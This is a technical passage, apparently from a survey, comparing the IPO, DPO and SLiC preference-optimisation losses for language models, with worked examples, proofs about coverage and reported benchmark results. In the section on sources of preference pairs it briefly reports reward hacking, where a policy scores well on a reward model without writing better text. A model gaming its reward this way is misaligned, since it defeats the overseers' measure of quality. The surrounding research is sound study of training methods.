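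Suppose many people judge this pair, a share α of them prefers the first response, and neither response appears in any other pair. The IPO loss is then lowest at h = (2α − 1)/(2τ), while the DPO loss is lowest at h = log(α/(1 − α))/β.

| Share preferring the first response | DPO margin (β = 0.1) | IPO margin (τ = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 4.1 | 1.0 |
| 80% | 13.9 | 3.0 |
| 99% | 46.0 | 4.9 |
| 100% | No finite value | 5.0 |

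The difference is largest for near-unanimous preferences but considerable elsewhere. The policy starts to rank this pair correctly at h = 2. With τ = β = 0.1 and a 60% majority, DPO passes this threshold and IPO does not, because IPO needs a majority of more than 70%. Setting τ equal to β therefore does not make the two methods keep the policy equally close to the reference model.

### One minimum, under a condition

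Azar and colleagues also prove that the IPO loss, averaged over all pairs that μ could produce, has only one local minimum, so training cannot get stuck at another. The theorem requires μ and πref to have the same support, meaning that they give positive probability to the same responses, and it covers only policies with that support.

This follows from giving every response a score s(y) and making the policy's probabilities proportional to exp(s(y)). The loss is then a quadratic function of the scores. Its quadratic part is a sum of terms (s(y) − s(y′))², each weighted by how often μ produces that pair. The loss therefore curves upwards in every direction except the one that changes all the scores by the same amount, which leaves the policy unchanged.

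If πref can generate responses that μ never produces, many policies reach the same minimum loss. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (Jiang, Huang and Wei, 2024) objects more generally that IPO controls the ratio between two responses' probabilities but not how far each probability moves from its value under the reference model.

The proof also assumes that each response's score can change independently. A language model computes all the scores from the same weights, so its loss is not a simple quadratic function of those weights. And a finite dataset contains only a tiny fraction of the possible pairs.

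### Three small examples

The original paper tests IPO only on problems with a handful of responses and no prompt, called bandits in reinforcement learning. These are useful tests because one can calculate the right answer.

In the simplest case, the reference model gives each of two responses a probability of 0.5, and people always prefer the first. The win rates are 0.75 and 0.25, so the margin at the optimum is 1/(2τ) and the first response gets a probability of σ(1/(2τ)). This is 0.51 for τ = 10, 0.62 for τ = 1 and 0.99 for τ = 0.1. DPO's optimum gives the first response a probability of 1 for all three values of τ.

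Another example has three responses and three recorded preferences: a over b, b over c, and a over c. Azar and colleagues trained policies on these for 18,000 steps, repeating each run ten times. DPO put all the probability on a for every value of the coefficient, whereas IPO stayed closer to the uniform reference model as τ increased.

Here, IPO cannot reach the target for every pair at once. At τ = 1, each target is 0.5, but if a leads b by 0.5 and b leads c by 0.5, a must lead c by 1. The loss is lowest when a leads b and b leads c by one third each, so a leads c by two thirds. The probabilities of a, b and c are then 0.45, 0.32 and 0.23. The loss sets a finite target for every pair, but the final margins also depend on which other pairs are in the dataset.

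A response that never wins is a more common problem than one that always does. In a large set of possible responses, many will appear only once, and about half of those will lose. Suppose the dataset contains one preference for a over b, one for b over a, and one for a over c, again with a uniform reference model. The first two preferences cancel out, so both methods keep a and b equally likely. DPO then drives the probability of c to zero on the strength of a single loss. IPO leaves it at 32% for τ = 10, 23% for τ = 1 and 0.3% for τ = 0.1. (Azar and colleagues print this dataset without the comparison between a and c. Neither loss would then move c, although their figure shows it moving, so the calculation here includes that comparison.)

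Azar and colleagues argue that a policy should stay close to the reference model when it has little evidence about a response. IPO keeps it close only if τ is large enough, as the last of those figures shows.

### The same target for every pair

If each pair has one label, IPO uses the same target for all of them. The target is 1/(2τ) whether the pair is a correct answer and nonsense or two nearly identical answers that an annotator hesitated between. The target also doesn't depend on response length. A margin of 5 is a large change for five-token responses, about 1 per token, but only about 0.01 per token for 500-token responses.

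*Robust Preference Optimization* (2024) instead gives each pair its own finite target. It first trains an explicit reward model, then trains the policy so that the difference between its implicit rewards for the two answers matches the difference between the explicit ones. A slightly better answer then gets a smaller target than a much better one. This brings back the separate reward model and its mistakes, and the method adds a form of pessimism to allow for uncertainty about the rewards.

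IPO's target is also relative to the reference model, so training increases the preferred response's relative probability even on pairs that the reference model already handles well. If the reference model makes the preferred response 20 times as likely as the other, a target of 5 makes it about 3,000 times as likely. Hu, Kong and colleagues prove a more general result for a family of losses that includes DPO and IPO. Under fairly mild assumptions, any loss in this family that improves the policy on prompts where the reference model is poor must make it worse on prompts where the reference model was already ideal.

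For Hu, Kong and colleagues, the ideal policy has probabilities that mirror people's preferences. In one test, it gave three responses probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. With a very small coefficient, both DPO and IPO put nearly all the probability on the first response. This is a fault if users want varied answers, but less clearly so if they want the best answer every time. The RLHF objective has the same tendency when its KL penalty is weak. Hu, Kong and colleagues also trained Pythia-2.8B on Anthropic's dialogue data. With GPT-4 as the judge, their own method, EXPO, produced better responses than either DPO or IPO.

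### IPO and DPO on language models

Azar and colleagues left experiments on language models to later work and gave no advice on choosing τ for them. Some researchers have reused DPO's usual value of 0.1. *GAW-PO* (2026) does this, which makes the target 5.

*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) used the same value in a comparison on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The models were versions of Qwen 2.5, and the preference pairs came from models' own attempts at the training problems. The table shows the percentage of test problems solved.

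| Model size | DPO | IPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters | 34.0 | 34.5 |
| 1.5 billion parameters | 49.1 | 52.2 |
| 7 billion parameters | 83.9 | 81.4 |

At 1.5 billion parameters, the scores are averages over three runs. IPO's lead of about 3 points is large compared with the standard deviation between runs, which was 0.6 points for DPO and 0.2 for IPO. At 7 billion parameters, DPO scores higher than IPO. Li trained those models with LoRA, which adjusts a small set of added weights, and a software fault made repeated DPO runs identical, so there is no estimate of how much these scores would vary by chance.

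Li also compared 20 variants of DPO at 1.5 billion parameters, with five runs each, and concluded that none was significantly better than the original. IPO scored 52.4 and DPO 49.8, with a p-value of 0.061. Li required 0.0026 to allow for the number of comparisons. With so few runs, a threshold this strict would detect only very large differences, so the result is weak evidence that IPO and DPO perform equally well. Li used default settings for each method, which may have suited some better than others.

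Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025), in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, did tune both methods, trying six values of the coefficient and several learning rates. When they trained a Llama model with 3 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, GPT-4o preferred IPO's summaries to the reference summaries 91.4% of the time, and DPO's 91.2% of the time. When they trained Mistral 7B on general instructions, IPO had the highest length-adjusted score among eight methods on AlpacaEval 2, an automated test of chat responses. Another method, SimPO, came first on the ArenaHard benchmark.

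*RLHF Algorithms Ranked* (Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues, 2025), a larger study, also tuned each method extensively. According to Li, it covered 17 algorithms and 3,500 runs. IPO and DPO were among the five algorithms that consistently performed best.

These comparisons show no reliable advantage for either method, possibly because IPO's tuned targets are too large to make much difference. The best τ that Gorbatovski and colleagues found was 0.005 for summarisation and 0.001 for general instructions, which set target margins of 100 and 500. With a target of 500, IPO's gradient with respect to h shrinks by only 10% as h goes from 0 to 50. For the Llama model with 8 billion parameters, the best β for DPO was 0.003, at which DPO's weight shrinks by about 7% over the same range. Both losses therefore push almost steadily on every pair, at least until the margins become very large.

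Training in these comparisons also ended well before the limit that Azar and colleagues' overfitting argument concerns, which is the policy that DPO approaches if training continues. Gorbatovski and colleagues trained for one pass over the preference data, and Li trained for three. IPO's advantage in the limit follows from the mathematics, but these experiments do not establish how many passes a language model needs before that advantage matters.

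## How SLiC works and how the three losses compare

IPO stops increasing a pair's relative margin h once it reaches a target. Sequence Likelihood Calibration (SLiC) also stops at a target margin, but it computes the margin from the policy's probabilities alone, without comparing them to a reference model's. SLiC is the oldest of the three methods, and its first version did not use human preferences.

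### Ranking a model's own outputs

A model that summarises news articles usually learns from one human-written summary per article, so its training data contains no comparisons between summaries. *Calibrating Sequence likelihood Improves Conditional Language Generation* (Zhao, Khalman and colleagues, 2022) describes a known problem with such models. As software searches through more candidate outputs and keeps the most probable one, quality rises at first and then falls. Developers worked around this by adjusting scores for length and blocking repeated phrases.

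SLiC adds a training stage after supervised fine-tuning. The fine-tuned model generates several candidates for each training input, and each candidate gets a score for its similarity to the human text, computed from the model's own internal representations of short spans of tokens. Training then raises the probabilities of the more similar candidates relative to the others. The model generates all the candidates before this training begins, so the data stay fixed.

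Zhao, Khalman and colleagues tried four losses. The simplest takes two candidates and trains the model to make the one more similar to the human text more probable by a fixed margin. It improved the average ROUGE score, a measure of word overlap with the human text, by 4.27% across four summarisation datasets. A loss whose margin grew with the difference in similarity improved it by 3.63%. The researchers conclude that the order of the candidates matters more than their exact similarity scores.

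The calibrated models also needed fewer workarounds. Their quality kept rising as the search considered more candidates. Removing the length adjustment lowered the fine-tuned model's score by about 5% but barely changed the calibrated model's.

### The hinge loss and the supervised term

Nothing in this procedure requires similarity to a human text. Any rule that picks the better of two responses will do, and Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *SLiC-HF*, used human preferences (HF stands for "human feedback"). Their loss for one pair is

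max(0, δ − log π(yw|x) + log π(yl|x)) − λ log π(y_ref|x)

The first term is a hinge loss. It is zero when the preferred response's log-probability exceeds the dispreferred one's by at least δ, and it grows linearly as the gap falls below δ. The running pair starts at −40 for the preferred response and −38 for the dispreferred one, so with δ = 1 the loss is 1 + 40 − 38 = 3. After training moves the pair to −41 and −43, the gap is 2 and the loss is zero. The loss first reached zero at a gap of 1, when the preferred response was about 2.7 times as likely as the other.

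The second term, weighted by λ, is the ordinary supervised fine-tuning loss on a target text y_ref. The target can be a human-written response or the best of several responses from the model itself. This term indirectly discourages the policy from drifting far from the fine-tuned model. The fine-tuned model already gives such texts fairly high probabilities, and a policy that drifts far from it will usually give them lower ones.

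Neither term contains πref, so training needs no frozen copy of the model. According to the SLiC-HF paper, the method keeps one network in memory, compared with four for PPO. The memory saving over DPO is smaller because DPO needs the reference model only once, before training starts.

The supervised term may matter less than the formula suggests. When Zhao, Khalman and colleagues removed the corresponding term from the original method, about 85% of the improvement remained. They also found that a KL penalty towards the fine-tuned model worked about as well as the supervised term.

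### Recorded pairs or ranked samples

SLiC-HF has two variants, which apply the same loss to different pairs. The direct variant trains on recorded human comparisons. For the Reddit summarisation task, these were about 64,000 comparisons of summaries written by other models. Most people who use DPO also train on recorded comparisons of other models' outputs.

The other variant, sample-and-rank, takes several steps.

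1. The human comparisons train a ranking model, which reads a post and two summaries and picks the better summary.
2. The fine-tuned policy writes eight summaries for each of about 123,000 posts.
3. The ranking model runs a knockout tournament among the eight. Each of the seven matches produces a preference pair.
4. The policy trains on these pairs.

Sample-and-rank is still offline training, since the policy generates nothing after step 2. But the behaviour distribution μ is now the starting policy, and a model supplies the labels. Because the policy does not change during sampling, many machines can generate the summaries in parallel, whereas PPO has to wait for each update before sampling again.

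A reward model that scores one summary at a time can replace the ranking model. At 11 billion parameters each, the ranking model agreed with 73.2% of held-out human choices and the reward model with 71.3%. Zhao, Joshi and colleagues suggest that scoring summaries separately adds noise, because the human labelers judged them in pairs.

### Results on Reddit summaries

The main experiments used a T5 policy with 770 million parameters. The 11-billion-parameter ranking model compared its summaries with ones written by people.

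| Training | Average words | Win rate against human summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 23.6 | 44.96% |
| More fine-tuning, on preferred summaries only | 31.2 | 51.65% |
| More fine-tuning, on the best of eight samples | 28.3 | 65.43% |
| SLiC-HF, direct | 41.0 | 82.92% |
| SLiC-HF, sample-and-rank | 38.0 | 86.21% |

The second and fourth rows use the same human comparisons. Imitating the preferred summaries gained about 7 points, and contrasting them with the dispreferred ones gained 38. The dispreferred summaries therefore carried much of the useful information, at least as this judge measured it.

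The gap of about 3 points between the two SLiC-HF variants is harder to interpret. The model that judged the summaries had also labelled the training pairs for sample-and-rank, which gave that variant an advantage. When the reward model labelled the pairs instead, sample-and-rank scored 82.42%, slightly below the direct variant.

The direct variant's loss fell as expected, but its summaries kept getting longer, whereas sample-and-rank converged reliably. The 82.92% comes from a checkpoint, selected using the ranking model, from before the summaries had grown too long. The team hypothesizes that the direct variant suffers from training on other models' summaries, which may be quite unlike anything the policy would write.

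People compared summaries from sample-and-rank with those from a 6-billion-parameter model that Stiennon and colleagues had trained with PPO in 2020. They preferred the SLiC-HF summaries 66% of the time when the ranking model had labelled the pairs, and 56% of the time when the reward model had labelled them, though the second result was not statistically significant. In the 66% comparison, SLiC-HF's summaries were also longer, at about 37 words against 33, and its win rate was similar to PPO's after the team controlled for length. The SLiC-HF policy was much smaller than the PPO model, but its ranking model was larger than the PPO model's 6-billion-parameter reward model. These results show that sample-and-rank could compete with one early PPO model. The comparison did not include the direct variant.

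### How each loss pulls on a pair

The three losses apply to the same pair. At the start h = 0, and after training has moved the log-probabilities to −41 and −43, h = 4.

| Loss | At h = 0 | At h = 4 | Where the push ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO (β = 0.1) | 0.693 | 0.513 | Never |
| IPO (τ = 0.1) | 25 | 1 | h = 5 |
| SLiC (δ = 1, hinge term only) | 3 | 0 | h = 3 |

The slopes of the losses are more informative than their values, which are not comparable because each loss has its own scale. Gradient descent increases h where the slope is negative and decreases it where the slope is positive. The next table assumes that the reference model gives the two responses equal probabilities, so h is also the gap that SLiC measures.

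| Loss | Slope at h = 0 | Slope at h = 5 | Slope at h = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO (β = 0.1) | −0.05 | −0.038 | −0.0007 |
| IPO (τ = 0.1) | −10 | 0 | +90 |
| SLiC (δ = 1) | −1 | 0 | 0 |

DPO's push to widen the gap weakens as the gap grows but never reaches zero. IPO's push weakens steadily, reaches zero at the target and then reverses, so that at h = 50 it is nine times as strong as the initial push, in the opposite direction. SLiC's push is constant until the gap reaches δ, after which the pair has no further effect, even if updates from other pairs widen its gap beyond δ.

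A pair that already meets SLiC's margin has no effect on training through the hinge term. *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) expresses this with influence scores, which estimate how much training on one pair improves the policy on held-out preferences. Under a hinge loss, a pair that meets the margin scores exactly zero. The hinge term therefore trains only on pairs that the policy has not yet fitted, which probably include many of the mislabelled ones.

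### The right order or an improvement on the reference

The biggest difference between SLiC and the other two losses does not show in the slope table, because the probabilities there are equal. SLiC requires the policy to make the preferred response at least e^δ times as probable as the other, while DPO and IPO reward only a shift towards the preferred response relative to the reference model. The next table shows the effect of this difference for pairs with different values of log(πref(yw|x)/πref(yl|x)), which are listed in the first column. The running pair has a value of −2.

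| Reference log-ratio | h at which SLiC stops (δ = 1) | Policy's log-ratio at IPO's target (τ = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | −2 | 8 |
| 0 | 1 | 5 |
| −2 | 3 | 3 |
| −20 | 21 | −15 |

In the top row, the reference model already ranks the pair correctly. SLiC's hinge loss starts at zero and would stay there if the preferred response lost some of its lead, whereas IPO still widens the lead. In the bottom row, the reference model strongly favours the wrong response. SLiC's loss stays above zero until the policy ranks the pair correctly, but IPO's loss reaches zero while the dispreferred response is still about 3 million times as likely as the preferred one. Chen and colleagues prove that whenever the reference log-ratio is below −1/(2τ), an IPO loss of zero means that the policy ranks the pair wrongly.

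DPO keeps training on a pair while the model ranks it in the wrong order, but it gives the pair less weight as the loss falls. With β = 0.1, the bottom pair changes order only when its loss has fallen to 0.127, and by then its weight has dropped from 0.5 to 0.12.

SLiC's requirement seems more natural than that of DPO and IPO, since people sample from the policy and not from its ratio to the reference model. But longer responses have lower probabilities, whatever their quality, so when people prefer the longer response, SLiC training has to make up the whole difference. In DPO and IPO most of the difference cancels, because the reference model also gives longer responses lower probabilities. SLiC's need to make up the difference might have contributed to the growing length of the direct variant's summaries, although Zhao, Joshi and colleagues do not propose it as a cause.

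A policy's ranking accuracy is the share of pairs in which it gives the preferred response the higher probability. DPO users often monitor a different accuracy during training, which counts a pair as correct when h is above zero. By that measure, the running pair is correct at h = 1 even though the policy still ranks it in the wrong order, while the pair with a reference log-ratio of 3 is incorrect at h = −2 even though its order is right. The low ranking accuracies of Zephyr and Llama 2 Chat were typical. Chen and colleagues found accuracies below 60% on common datasets for most of the preference-trained models they tested. The reference models also had low accuracies to begin with, and fine-tuning them on the preferred responses hardly helped.

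A model can get better at ranking responses without getting better at writing them. Chen and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B with DPO and had GPT-4 judge its responses to 500 prompts. Early in training, ranking accuracy and win rate rose together. As the weights moved further from their starting point, win rate fell, even though ranking accuracy and the loss on test data kept improving.

They also multiplied the reference log-ratio in the DPO loss by a factor γ between 0 and 2. Setting γ to 0 removes the reference model, leaving a loss similar to SLiC's hinge but smooth. The two measures moved together more closely when γ was large. To explain this, they speculate that widening the margins too far damages the general writing ability the model acquired in pretraining. If so, ignoring the reference model makes it easier to rank the recorded pairs correctly but removes some protection against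 that damage.

### Two losses called SLiC

Many later comparisons use the name "SLiC" for a different loss:

max(0, 1 − βh)

This loss is still a hinge, but it acts on the relative margin h, so it requires the reference model's log-probabilities, and it has no supervised term. With β = 0.1, it keeps increasing h until h = 10, even if the policy ranked the pair correctly from the start. For the pair with a reference log-ratio of −20, training stops while the policy still ranks the pair incorrectly, as it does with IPO.

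Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), several of whom had worked on SLiC-HF, introduced this change in *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization*. They point out that DPO amounts to logistic regression on the preference pairs and that SLiC is almost a support vector machine, an older kind of classifier that uses the hinge loss. Dividing SLiC's probabilities by the reference model's makes it the support vector machine counterpart of DPO. They call this version "hinge-norm" to distinguish it from the original.

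The distinction is sometimes lost in software. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) presents a hinge loss with reference probabilities as SLiC-HF and implements it through the "hinge" option of TRL, a widely used training library. Its code loads a reference model, which the original method was designed to avoid. Without the formula, readers therefore can't tell whether a result for "SLiC" applies to the original method.

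### One family of losses

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Preference Optimization* (GPO), place DPO, IPO and the normalised SLiC in one family. Each loss has the form f(βh), where f is convex. DPO uses the logistic loss, IPO the squared loss (βh − 1)² with β = 2τ, and SLiC the hinge loss. All three functions are standard in classification, where they replace a count of errors, which is hard to minimise directly. Other textbook functions yield new methods, and the team tried three.

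The equivalence between DPO and RLHF extends to every loss in this family. The policy that minimises any of these losses is also the best RLHF policy for the reward that minimises the same loss. The reward depends on the loss. For data that fit the Bradley–Terry model, the logistic loss recovers the true rewards up to a constant, while the squared loss recovers win rates.

Near the start of training, h is small, and a smooth loss is approximately

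f(0) + f′(0) β × (average h) + ½ f″(0) β² × (average h²)

Since f′(0) is negative, the middle term pushes h up. The last term penalises movement away from the reference model in either direction. Every smooth loss in the family therefore resembles IPO at first, and the ratio of f″(0) to the size of f′(0) determines how strongly it restrains the policy. This ratio is 1 for the squared loss and ½ for the logistic loss, so DPO initially behaves like IPO with half the penalty coefficient. The hinge has no curvature at h = 0, so it does not restrain the policy until h reaches the hinge's corner.

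Tang and colleagues show that RLHF's KL penalty has the same gradient as a squared penalty on log-ratios, averaged over the policy's own responses. An offline loss, however, can average its penalty only over responses in the dataset. When they trained summarisation models with the squared loss, the offline penalty and the KL divergence moved together if β was large. With a small β, the policy moved further from the reference model and the two tracked each other less closely.

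To compare the losses, they used a preference model with 11 billion parameters in place of human judgement. They trained policies for 20,000 steps with each loss and many values of β. For every loss, quality rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew, and the peaks had similar heights at similar divergences. But the best β was around 1 for the squared loss and its truncated variant, and closer to 10 for most of the others. In a second evaluation, with Google's PaLM 2 as the judge, the losses again performed about equally well, and the choice of β mattered more than the choice of loss.

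Those values of β do not transfer to other experiments. PaLM 2 worked best with values between 0.1 and 1, whereas Gorbatovski and colleagues found that 0.003 was best for DPO on an 8-billion-parameter Llama. A comparison that gives every loss the same default coefficient may therefore show little more than which loss that default suits.

### The loss against the source of the pairs

Liu and colleagues compared three losses and three sources of preference pairs in one experiment, training the 770-million-parameter T5. The pairs came from the recorded human comparisons, sample-and-rank, and a new procedure called Statistical Rejection Sampling Optimization (RSO).

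RSO is designed to draw responses from the optimal policy, the one that training is meant to reach. This policy is the fine-tuned model's distribution reweighted by exp(r/β), so RSO approximates it by sampling from the fine-tuned model and discarding some of the responses. For each prompt, the model generates 64 candidates, and RSO keeps a candidate with probability exp((r − r_max)/β), where r_max is the highest reward among those not yet accepted. With β = 0.5, a candidate is kept 37% of the time if its reward is 0.5 below r_max, and about 2% of the time if it is 2 below. RSO stops after keeping eight candidates, which a ranking model then labels in pairs.

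PaLM 2 judged the results. The table shows how often it preferred the trained model's output to the reference text.

| Task and loss | Recorded pairs | Sample-and-rank | RSO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, DPO | 67.7 | 69.0 | 71.9 |
| Summaries, original hinge | 60.5 | 67.3 | 69.3 |
| Summaries, hinge-norm | 66.6 | 68.5 | 70.8 |
| Dialogue, DPO | 24.0 | 39.6 | 41.0 |
| Dialogue, original hinge | 15.7 | 30.7 | 32.6 |
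| Dialogue, hinge-norm | 22.9 | 36.0 | 38.6 |

For DPO and hinge-norm, the source of the preference pairs made more difference than the choice of loss. The two losses are within about 1 point of each other on summaries and 4 points on dialogue. Switching from recorded comparisons to RSO pairs gains about 4 points on summaries and 16 or 17 on dialogue.

The original hinge did worst in every column, which supports including the reference model. On summaries, however, both reward models trained on the human comparisons scored it higher than DPO. The researchers interpret this as reward hacking, in which a policy learns to score well on a particular reward model without writing better text. They left SLiC's supervised term out of these runs because tests had shown no significant benefit from it.

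The advantage of sampled pairs has more than one possible cause. Sample-and-rank and RSO change the source of the responses, but they also use labels from a ranking model 14 times the size of the policy, and they may use different prompts. Zhang (2026), in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, attributes much of the advantage of repeated rounds of DPO to the explicit preference model that supplies the labels. Zhang's method trains such a model and transfers its estimated preference probabilities to the policy offline.

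Human raters also disagreed with PaLM 2 about sample-and-rank. When they chose among summaries from three DPO-trained models, they picked the RSO model's 48% of the time, the recorded-pairs model's 21% and the sample-and-rank model's 10%. RSO won on dialogue too, but there sample-and-rank beat recorded pairs by 22% to 15%. Sampling from the starting model therefore did not reliably improve results by itself.

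A larger policy, with 11 billion parameters, narrowed the gap on summarization, the easier task. DPO scored 85.0 with recorded pairs and 86.0 with RSO's pairs. On dialogue the gap was still large, at 52.8 against 70.3.

### Pairwise and pointwise losses

Gorbatovski and colleagues, whose tuned comparison found DPO and IPO nearly equal, did not test SLiC. They did find that whether a loss is pairwise or pointwise mattered more than its exact formula. DPO, IPO and two other methods in their study are pairwise, meaning that the loss depends only on the difference between the two responses' scores. Four others are pointwise, meaning that they separately raise the preferred response's score and lower the dispreferred one's, even when the gap between them is already wide.

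On an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the pairwise methods scored between 19.0 and 21.5 on the ArenaHard benchmark and the pointwise ones between 13.5 and 17.3. Of the 70 ways to divide the eight methods into two groups of four, this one gave the largest difference (p = 0.014). With a 3-billion-parameter model the results were mixed, and on Reddit summaries nearly every method won more than 90% of comparisons. The team attributes the difference to pointwise losses using some of the model's capacity to shift all the scores for a prompt up or down, which doesn't change the ranking. That would matter most on tasks of intermediate difficulty, where capacity is limited but sufficient to make progress.

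SLiC's hinge loss is pairwise, so by this account it should perform about as well as DPO and IPO after tuning, as GPO found for the normalised version. The account doesn't cover SLiC's supervised term, which raises the probability of one text regardless of any comparison. Gorbatovski and colleagues tested a similar term in ORPO, a pairwise method that normally includes one. Starting from a fine-tuned model, ORPO scored 24.1 on AlpacaEval 2 without the term and 13.4 with it. ORPO gives the supervised term at least as much weight as the preference term, whereas SLiC's weight, λ, can be much smaller, so the term may reduce SLiC's performance less.

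## What the pairs leave undetermined

A pairwise loss depends only on the policy's probability for one response in a pair relative to the other. It does not directly constrain responses that appear in no pair, which include almost everything a language model could write.

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C, and the reference model gives each a probability of one third. The dataset compares A with B many times, with A winning 75% of the comparisons, and never includes C. With β = 1, the DPO loss is lowest at h = log 3 ≈ 1.10, so every policy that makes A three times as likely as B is optimal, regardless of how much probability it gives C.

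| | A | B | C | KL from the reference model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First policy | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.09 |
| Second policy | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.96 | 0.91 |

IPO with τ ≈ 0.23 has the same target for h, so its loss is also equal for the two policies. SLiC's hinge term depends on the same ratio of A to B, so it is equal for both. Only SLiC's supervised term would distinguish the policies. If its target text is A, this term adds 0.69λ to the first policy's loss and 3.51λ to the second's.

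The second policy nearly always writes C, which nobody has judged. Whether training ends near that policy depends on the network and the optimiser. If every response had its own adjustable score, gradient descent would raise A's score, lower B's by the same amount and leave C's unchanged, giving final probabilities of 0.52 for A, 0.17 for B and 0.30 for C. But all responses in a language model share the same weights, so an update for A and B also moves C, in a direction that the loss does not control.

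RLHF starts with the same gap in its data, but its reward model assigns C a reward, and that reward helps determine the optimal policy even if it is wrong. If C gets the same reward as A, the optimal probabilities of A, B and C are 0.43, 0.14 and 0.43. If C gets the same reward as B, they are 0.60, 0.20 and 0.20.

### Two conditions on coverage

*The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) uses examples like this to separate DPO and IPO from RLHF. It measures coverage by the ratio π(y|x)/πref(y|x) and assumes that the reference model generated the dataset, so μ and πref are the same.

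Global coverage holds if a single finite constant, C_glo, bounds the ratio π(y|x)/πref(y|x) for every policy π, prompt x and response y. For any response y, there is a policy that always produces y, so C_glo must be at least 1/πref(y|x). A 40-token response with a log-probability of −40 under the reference model therefore requires C_glo to be above 10¹⁷. If the reference model gives any response a probability of zero, global coverage fails.

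The weaker condition bounds the ratio only for policies in a "KL ball" around the reference model, meaning those whose average KL divergence from it is at most ε. The bound is always finite, but it can be very large because the KL divergence averages the logarithm of the ratio. With a divergence of 2, a response with a policy probability of 0.5 can be about 55 times as likely as under the reference model, and one with a policy probability of 0.1 can be about 485 million times as likely.

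### How a small error turns into an infinite one

Xu and colleagues had already constructed a DPO solution that produces a response RLHF never would, but their example required unanimous preferences and arbitrarily large reward errors. Song and colleagues require neither. They assume that the true reward is bounded and that DPO's implicit reward, after adjustment for the partition function, is accurate on average over the reference model's responses. They prove that whenever global coverage fails, some policy meets this accuracy condition and still scores minus infinity on the RLHF objective.

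The construction again uses three responses, but now the reference model gives C zero probability, and so does the optimal policy. Lowering the optimal policy's implicit rewards for A and B by 0.01 each, with β = 0.1, multiplies both probabilities by exp(−0.01/0.1) ≈ 0.905. The remaining 9.5% of the probability must go to C, the only other response. The KL divergence is then infinite because it contains the logarithm of 0.095 divided by zero. The same error would move 1% of the probability to C with β = 1 and 63% with β = 0.01.

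DPO's loss does not change in this example, because equal shifts in the two implicit rewards cancel in h. The accuracy condition, which limits such shifts, is therefore stricter than anything DPO training enforces. For IPO, the researchers make the even stronger assumption that training finds an exact minimum of the loss with unlimited data. The minimum still fixes only the ratio of A to B and leaves C undetermined. This is consistent with the uniqueness theorem of Azar and colleagues, which considers only policies with the same support as μ.

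These worst-case results show that the condition allows a terrible policy, but not how often training would produce one.

When global coverage holds, Song and colleagues prove that DPO falls short of the best achievable objective by at most a constant times C_glo × √ε, where ε is now the mean squared error of the implicit reward. RLHF has a bound of the same form, with the KL-ball constant in place of C_glo. This constant is enough because RLHF's policy stays close to the reference model. If the reward model's scores always lie between −R′ and R′, the resulting policy, πref exp(r/β)/Z, has a KL divergence of at most 2R′/β from the reference model, so only coverage within a KL ball of that radius matters.

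Neither bound gives a useful number for a language model. With R′ = 1 and β = 0.1, the radius is 20, and a policy within that radius can make a response e⁴⁰ times as likely as the reference model does. The theorems show that RLHF's worst case is finite under conditions where DPO's may not be.

The survey *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) attributes this separation to exploration: uncovered responses produce no gradient in offline training, while online methods can discover good ones. In the proof, however, RLHF's reward model learns from the same fixed pairs, so sampling C produces a score for it but no new evidence about its quality. Instead, sampling lets training measure the KL divergence on the responses the policy writes.

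### Zero probabilities and bounded rewards

Real language models give every response a positive probability, however small, so the loss from moving probability to C is finite rather than infinite, and possibly tolerable. Suppose the reference model writes C one time in a million. The KL penalty for moving 9.5% of the probability to C is then about 0.11, and there is a further loss because C is a worse answer. If C had a reference log-probability of −200, the penalty would be about 1.9.

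A milder version of the problem remains, which Song and colleagues describe with a general formula in an appendix. In one case of that formula, the reference model gives a response a probability of 1 in 10,000, and the response's implicit reward is 10 points too high. Because the response is so rare, this adds only 0.01 to the mean squared error. But with β = 0.1, it multiplies the response's odds by e¹⁰⁰, so the policy produces that response almost every time. The DPO loss does nothing to prevent such a large error if the response appears in no pair.

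The second premise, that only RLHF has a bounded reward, is more contentious. Song and colleagues acknowledge that RLHF would also fail on their counterexample if the reward model could give C an unlimited score. They defend the difference by pointing out that developers routinely clip or normalise reward scores, whereas DPO's implicit reward has no natural limit. That describes practice fairly, but it also means that the separation results from the bound as well as from online sampling.

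A bound is weak protection. Suppose all three responses deserve a reward of −1, the reward model wrongly gives C a reward of 1, and the reference model writes C one time in a million. The mistake adds only four millionths to the mean squared error, but with β = 0.1, RLHF multiplies C's odds by e²⁰, and the policy writes C 99.8% of the time. Doubling β to 0.2 would reduce C's share to about 2%.

### When unseen responses share features with seen ones

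So far we have treated each response as a separate item, so that learning about A and B reveals nothing about C. But neural networks generalise from some responses to others, and Song and colleagues give an example in which this lets DPO succeed where it would otherwise fail.

In the paper's example, each response has two features: (1, 0) for A, (½, ½) for B and (0, 1) for C. The true reward weights these features by 1 and 10, which gives rewards of 1, 5.5 and 10. (The paper prints the weights in the opposite order, which would make C the worst response and contradict its conclusion.) The data compare only A and B, and from them a linear model can learn that B's reward is 4.5 higher. The features change by the same amount from B to C as from A to B, so the model must also put C's reward 4.5 above B's. With a uniform reference model and β = 10, the best policy gives A, B and C probabilities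 of 0.20, 0.31 and 0.49. DPO can learn this policy from pairs that don't include C, and doing so lowers the probabilities of both A and B from the reference model's 1/3.

In this setting, coverage depends on whether the features of the recorded responses span the feature space, and those of A and B span two dimensions. This condition is far easier to satisfy than a bound on every response's probability ratio. The researchers also simulated 100 responses with 16 features each and generated 10,000 preference pairs from the first 50. Both DPO and an online method raised the probability of the best response, even though it was not among those 50.

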